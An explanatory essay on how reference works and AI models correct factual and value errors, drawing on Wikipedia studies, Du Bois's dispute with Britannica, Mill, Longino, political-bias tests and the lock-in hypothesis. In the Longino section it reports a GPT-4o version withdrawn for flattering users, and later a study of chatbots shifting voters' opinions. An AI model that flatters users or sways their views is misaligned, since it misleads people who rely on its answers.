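These models were tiny by current standards, with 125 to 350 million weights, and most of the tests gave them no fresh human text after the first round. Operators of commercial assistants can filter their data and keep the old human text, so their models need not deteriorate as drastically. Perplexity also measures whether a model's text resembles Wikipedia's, not whether its facts are right. Hodel and West made their models different by giving them separate data, but the big assistants learn from many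 of the same websites and share many of the same errors. Three companies' assistants may therefore provide less protection than the three models did in the experiment.

### Whether people still contribute

Every version of this problem is milder if people keep adding their own evidence. Wikipedia's new editors come mainly from its readers, so an assistant that answers readers' questions could eventually leave the site with fewer contributors. Research so far has found less damage than many people predicted.

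*The death of Wikipedia*, by researchers at King's College London, compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia, six in languages where ChatGPT was available and six in languages where it wasn't. It found no fall in page views, visitors, edits or editors after ChatGPT's launch. Views and visitors rose, though by less in the languages with ChatGPT. Bayer's *ChatGPT did not kill Wikipedia, but might have reduced its growth* (2024) sums up the result in its title. The data end in January 2024, according to Newswav's *Wikipedia isn't dead yet, but AI poses major challenges, study finds*, so they miss the later drop in Wikipedia's traffic and the spread of AI summaries in search results.

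A total for a whole language can also hide losses on particular subjects. Bayer and Clayoquot (2025), in *Explaining the disappointing history of Flagged Revisions*, review a paper that tried to avoid this problem, by Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, who also include Acemoglu. Lyu and colleagues took every article that had been among the English Wikipedia's 1,000 most viewed in any month from July 2015 to November 2023, and had GPT-3.5 write an encyclopedia article on each subject. Then they separated the Wikipedia articles that resembled the AI's version from those that didn't. If people were replacing Wikipedia with ChatGPT, they should have done so mostly where ChatGPT could produce much the same text.

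After ChatGPT's launch, views of the similar articles fell relative to the others. The effect on edits was much weaker. This may mean that the people who maintain Wikipedia are less likely to leave than its readers, which would be good for error correction, at least for a while. Bayer thought the paper's approach might be the most solid among those he reviewed. But a commenter on his review pointed out that the two groups of articles seemed to be diverging before ChatGPT existed. If so, some of the difference had another cause. The paper also covers only the first year after the launch, when the free version of ChatGPT was far weaker than today's.

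Some of the more pessimistic research rests on weak evidence. *Death by AI*, by Wagner and Jiang, argues that bots are crowding out both readers and editors, which would turn Wikipedia's virtuous circle into a vicious one. Bayer objects that the paper counts all automated page views as visits by AI "answer bots" and treats ordinary editing bots as AI writers, although bots have edited Wikipedia since 2001. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but these numbers can't show that it is happening.

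Question-and-answer sites may be more vulnerable, because people who visit a site only for answers have less reason to return once they can get them elsewhere. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions in public. Burtch, Lee and Chen reported in 2024 that visits and new questions there had fallen after ChatGPT's launch, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well. They found no such fall in Reddit's programming communities, and suggested that social ties had kept people there.

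AI text has also begun to reach Wikipedia directly. Bayer and Clayoquot describe a study by Huang, Xu and colleagues that looked for words AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally". It estimated that AI had influenced about 1 to 2% of the text in certain categories of English articles by early 2025. An earlier study put the share of new English articles with substantial AI-written content at up to 5%. Both methods make mistakes in individual cases, since people also wrote "crucial" before 2022. These shares are small, and an editor may have checked every fact in a paragraph that a chatbot phrased. But if she didn't, and the paragraph says that the bridge opened in 1879, that year will be in the Wikipedia text the next model learns from.

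## How errors in values are found and changed

If a chatbot's paragraph adds the wrong year, 1879, to Wikipedia's article on the iron bridge, the historian's programme can still disprove it. No single document can disprove an entry that calls one race inferior to another, because people disagree about what would count as proof. The European Union publishes a corrigendum when a law contains a wrong number, but no office publishes corrections to moral judgements. The nearest equivalent is a decision like the American Psychiatric Association's in 1973 to stop classing homosexuality as a mental disorder, which gave reference works an authority to cite.

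Readers are also less likely to notice errors in values. Someone who shares a prejudice and finds it in an encyclopedia thinks the entry is accurate, and the editor who receives a complaint may share the prejudice. When both do, the chance of noticing and the chance that a report leads to a repair are both close to zero in the formula for survival time. A second source doesn't help if its writers grew up with the same prejudice.

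### Du Bois and the fourteenth edition

An entry in the 1911 Britannica, quoted in Art and Popular Culture's *Encyclopædia Britannica Eleventh Edition*, stated that Black people were mentally inferior to white people. A website that hosts the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Negro Race*, also from 1911, now labels the article as kept "for historical reasons only". Such a label is about the closest thing to an erratum that an error in values receives.

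Such beliefs shaped accounts of Reconstruction, the years after the American Civil War when Black men in the South first voted and held office. Many white historians described it as a disaster that a vengeful North had forced on the South. In the late 1920s Britannica's editors asked W. E. B. Du Bois, a leading Black scholar, for an article on the history of Black Americans. Library of America's *W.E.B. Du Bois (1868–1963)* quotes his recollection that they "cut out all my references to Reconstruction". After several attempts at compromise, he withdrew the article.

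Du Bois printed the disputed statement in his book *Black Reconstruction* (1935). In it, he wrote that white historians blamed Black ignorance and corruption for the failures of Reconstruction, and that Black Americans credited Black voters with bringing the South back into the Union and founding its public schools. He had noticed the error, reported it and written a correction that included the other side's view, but the process failed when the editors had to decide.

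Editors also heard from people who wanted the opposite change. Some decades earlier, Oglesby's *A literary fraud unmasked* had urged Confederate veterans to act against a Chicago version of the Britannica for falsifying the history of the South, and a veterans' camp in Atlanta appointed a committee. Oglesby and Du Bois both accused a reference work of falsifying history, so an editor couldn't have judged who was right by how strongly each complained.

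Pressure from outside Britannica eventually changed the standard account of Reconstruction. Most white historians ignored Du Bois's book at first. During the civil rights movement, historians such as John Hope Franklin and Kenneth Stampp rejected the old account, and Britannica later had Eric Foner, whose history of Reconstruction drew on Du Bois, write its article on the subject. The change took decades, and it might have taken longer if Du Bois had not found another publisher.

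### Mill's argument for hearing the other side

The philosopher John Stuart Mill explained in *On Liberty* (1859) why a society needs critics like Du Bois. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any person, government or generation can be wrong, even about the things it feels most certain of.
2. People can correct their mistakes, but only through experience and discussion. Experience alone isn't enough, because people have to argue about what it means.
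3. Discussion exposes mistakes only if people hear the objections at full strength, preferably from someone who believes them.
4. We are therefore justified in relying on an opinion only if others have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it.
5. So anyone who silences an opinion takes away the means of finding out that the accepted view is wrong, and also the best reason for trusting it if it is right.

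Mill added that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth. He also thought that a true opinion becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it, because people forget the reasons for it.

A reader who never meets an objection is no better placed to find her mistake than one whose government has banned it. Mill's argument is therefore still relevant to a default model, even though strictly speaking it is about censorship and the model doesn't silence anyone. Mill also feared the pressure of majority opinion as much as the law.

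A model can also supply, when asked, objections that a printed page leaves out. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for the best case against the 1929 Britannica's account of Reconstruction and get a competent answer in seconds. Mill thought people should hear objections from someone who believes them, but many people don't know such a person, and a model's version may be better than none. However, readers have to suspect that something is missing before they ask.

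Mill's argument has a gap, because freedom to object does little good if the people with the best objections lack the standing to get a reply. American historians of the 1920s were free to criticise one another, but the wrong account of Reconstruction still dominated, partly because Black scholars had few university posts and little access to the main journals.

### Longino's four conditions

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that evidence supports a conclusion only together with background assumptions, and that people who all share an assumption rarely notice it. Scientists therefore need criticism from people who don't share it. She set four conditions for such criticism to work, and we can apply them to reference sources too.

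| Condition | Edited works | Wikipedia | A model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for criticism | Letters, reviews and rival works | A public talk page for every article | Private chats and report forms, plus the press and research papers |
| Response to criticism | At the editors' discretion | Often quick on busy pages, sometimes none on quiet ones | Instant in the chat, but only the operator can change later answers |
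| Shared standards | House rules, often unpublished | Published policies that anyone can cite | Published behaviour documents, from some operators |
| Equality of authority | Editors decide, and usually favour recognised experts | Equal on paper, though experience and free time help | The operator decides |

By equality, Longino meant that a view shouldn't win because of its supporters' power or lose because of who its critics are, not that every opinion deserves the same weight. This is the condition that Du Bois's case most clearly fails, since he had a place to object, received replies, and appealed to standards of evidence that the editors claimed to share.

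A critic who gets a chatbot to agree with her has changed only that conversation, although the reply comes much faster than a letter from Chicago. The chatbot may also have agreed regardless of her argument. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users would have agreed with both Du Bois and Oglesby, even though their views conflicted.

### How Wikipedia settles disputes over neutrality

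Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to represent fairly all the significant views that reliable sources have published, and to give each view space according to its prominence in those sources. An article on the shape of the Earth therefore needn't give half its length to people who think it is flat. Editors should also attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

A Wikipedia editor who thinks an article is slanted starts by raising the problem on its talk page. If that fails, she can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, post on a noticeboard, or open a request for comment, which usually runs for about 30 days. An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion, and is supposed to weigh the arguments against policy instead of counting votes. The elected Arbitration Committee can ban people for their behaviour, but it doesn't rule on what an article should say.

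Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, tested this system in November 2025 when he argued that the article titled "Gaza genocide" stated a disputed charge as fact in Wikipedia's own voice, and that its opening should attribute the charge instead. Many editors replied that the article followed the weight of scholarship and that earlier discussions had settled the question. Wales had to argue his case on the talk page like any other editor. The Wikimedia Foundation also set up a working group that year to study common standards of neutrality across Wikipedia's languages.

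The neutrality rule has a serious weakness when published sources share a value error. A Wikipedia of 1929 would have given most of its article on Reconstruction to the views of the white historians, because they had written most of the respected books. But it would probably also have mentioned Du Bois's view, which Britannica's editors would not include, and cited a source that readers could follow.

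Wikipedia's editors aren't representative of the public either. In Wikimedia Foundation surveys from around 2020, about 15% of editors were women, and very few of the American editors were Black. Editors who have time for a month-long discussion also have more influence than those who don't. The AI system's operator could consult a representative national sample in a week, which Wikipedia has never tried to do for its disputes.

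### The documents operators publish

Some operators now publish the rules they want their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the version issued on 29 October 2026, which organises the rules around five values, including honesty, harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity remains the default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what a user would like to hear. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the new version yet and has asked for comments.

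The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

When it released an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI reported that it had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people as a step towards much broader public input. The company still makes the final decisions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users give directions within those boundaries.

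Anthropic trains its models using a constitution, which it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges external reviewers and lists "several Claude models" among its authors. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields including law, psychology and philosophy. Enterprise AI World describes the constitution as a work in progress. Earlier Claude models may be good at finding unclear passages, but they are less promising as critics of Anthropic's values because Anthropic trained them on those values.

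These documents do have an advantage over older reference works. A critic of OpenAI can quote the sentence she objects to, whereas Du Bois had to infer Britannica's policy from what its editors crossed out. An operator can also change a rule in one step and then train its models to apply it to every subject, though a bad rule would spread just as widely. Wikipedia's volunteers would have to find and rewrite each affected article, and Wikipedia still contains some text from the 1911 Britannica.

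### Testing models for political slant

Operators also test whether their models favour one side in politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. Another model scored the answers for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting political opinions as its own. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Emotional questions produced moderate bias, and the emotionally liberal ones produced the most.

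OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Any share measured across all responses will be small, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. At the estimated rate, an assistant that gave a billion answers a day could still give up to 100,000 biased ones.

Anthropic tests models for political bias by giving them pairs of requests from opposite sides of a topic, such as essays for and against a healthcare policy, and comparing the depth and quality of the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 such pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of them, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives later scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has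 also asked three outside organisations to review how its models handle free expression and politics.

In the 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both itself and its rivals. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, which is reassuring, since human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the graders sometimes applied different standards of fairness. GPT-5 could pass a pair of replies even when one sounded neutral and helpful but hadn't done what the user asked.

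Outside tests have produced less favorable results. The Washington Post asked several chatbots political questions in June 2026 and limited their answers to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). Thirty words leave little room for two sides, but according to The Decoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both 93% of the time.

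The choice of task can change how partisan a model appears. In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo ordered two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Researchers in Sweden gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT's texts were mostly neutral and that only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish tasks are closer to what people ask for, but the models will still name a candidate if a voter demands one.

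None of these tests can show whether the political middle is correct. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. That made its answer more balanced, but many people would say it also made the answer worse. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. In 1929, a model that repeated the usual story about Reconstruction would have scored well on a slant test, because by then few white politicians of either party disputed it.

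### The American order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI*, an order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The only example of a dogma in this passage is one that Trump's opponents tend to support, which is odd for an order that requires neutrality.

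The White House budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the rule without the reference to DEI. Vendors must supply documents about their models and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. An agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to fix a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

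The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has since softened its contract clause after receiving more than 75 public comments. The new version, in force since 19 October 2026, drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. A day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon issued its own guidance, which treats the order's principles as mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the Pentagon's template contracts.

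The order covers only what the government buys, but an operator may prefer to train one model for both the government and the public, and then a government contract could change the answers everyone gets. There is little sign of this so far. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little with the politics of Washington. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test of even-handedness as the campaign against "woke AI" intensified, but the company had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, before the order was issued.

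### Evidence that models change people's opinions

A slanted answer does more harm if it changes what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

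A model can shift opinions even if nobody tells it to. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with a chatbot for five exchanges. Among these voters, the lead of Joe Biden, then the Democratic candidate, over Donald Trump grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. People may vote differently from how they answer a survey minutes after a chat, so the effect may not carry over to votes.

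The same power can remove errors. Costello and colleagues reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers instructed the model to persuade people with evidence, and it could tailor that evidence to each person's reasons, which a printed encyclopedia can't do.

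### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a model's influence on what people believe could make a society's mistakes permanent. In their account, the model learns people's opinions, repeats them authoritatively, and then learns them again from the people it has convinced. Eventually everyone is too confident for contrary evidence to change their minds.

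In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Unlike the residents in the previous section's town, everyone takes a new measurement in each round. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines everyone's estimates. People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence. It already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same measurements twice.

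Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

If this number is below 1, the recycled part fades and new measurements lead everyone to the true value. If it is above 1, the recycled part grows exponentially, while new measurements add up only at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early measurements then never average out, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

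An AI with a billion users would presumably give each of them very little weight, so the number of users alone doesn't make lock-in almost certain. If the AI simply averaged its users, *λ*₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the expression would equal *λ*₂. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Many people do on medicine or tax law, and perhaps fewer do on abortion. The equations also assume a true number that people can measure, so they are of little use for moral questions, where there may be nothing to measure.

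Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in natural language, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, to simulate both 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, opinions that began far apart clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Using the same model for everyone also probably made agreement easier.

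The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT through another website. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, mainly those about morality, politics or religion. They looked for sudden changes in the trend on three dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT, because most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time.

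Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of moral ideas fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not. People may also mention fewer moral ideas to a chatbot without changing their beliefs. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred. Operators could run a much better test by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model and surveying them months later.

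### A correction or the owner's opinion

Historians could explain what was wrong with the old account of Reconstruction, so the new one was more than a change in editorial fashion. The old account left out the schools that Reconstruction governments had founded, relied on false beliefs about Black people's abilities, and treated corruption by Black officials as proof of unfitness while excusing it in white officials. Anyone could check these faults, regardless of who owned Britannica.

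In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions after Elon Musk disliked its answer about political violence. He complained about Grok's sources, but the new instructions weren't based on any new count of attacks. If Musk had disliked the opposite answer, xAI could have changed the instructions the other way for the same reason. This suggests that we can tell corrections from an owner's preferences by asking whether the stated reason would still support the change if the owner held the opposite opinion. An owner's preference may happen to improve an answer, but users' only reason to think so is their trust in the owner.

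A good reason for changing a rule isn't enough if nobody can challenge it, since the editors who cut Du Bois's paragraphs presumably thought they had good reasons too. An operator that changes a rule about moral or political answers could publish the old and new wording, its reason, and the strongest objections it received, with replies. It could seek those objections first from the people the rule describes, who are the most likely to see what others have missed. Du Bois got an answer from his editor and quoted it in his book, but someone who sends OpenAI an objection to the Model Spec today may never find out what happened to it.
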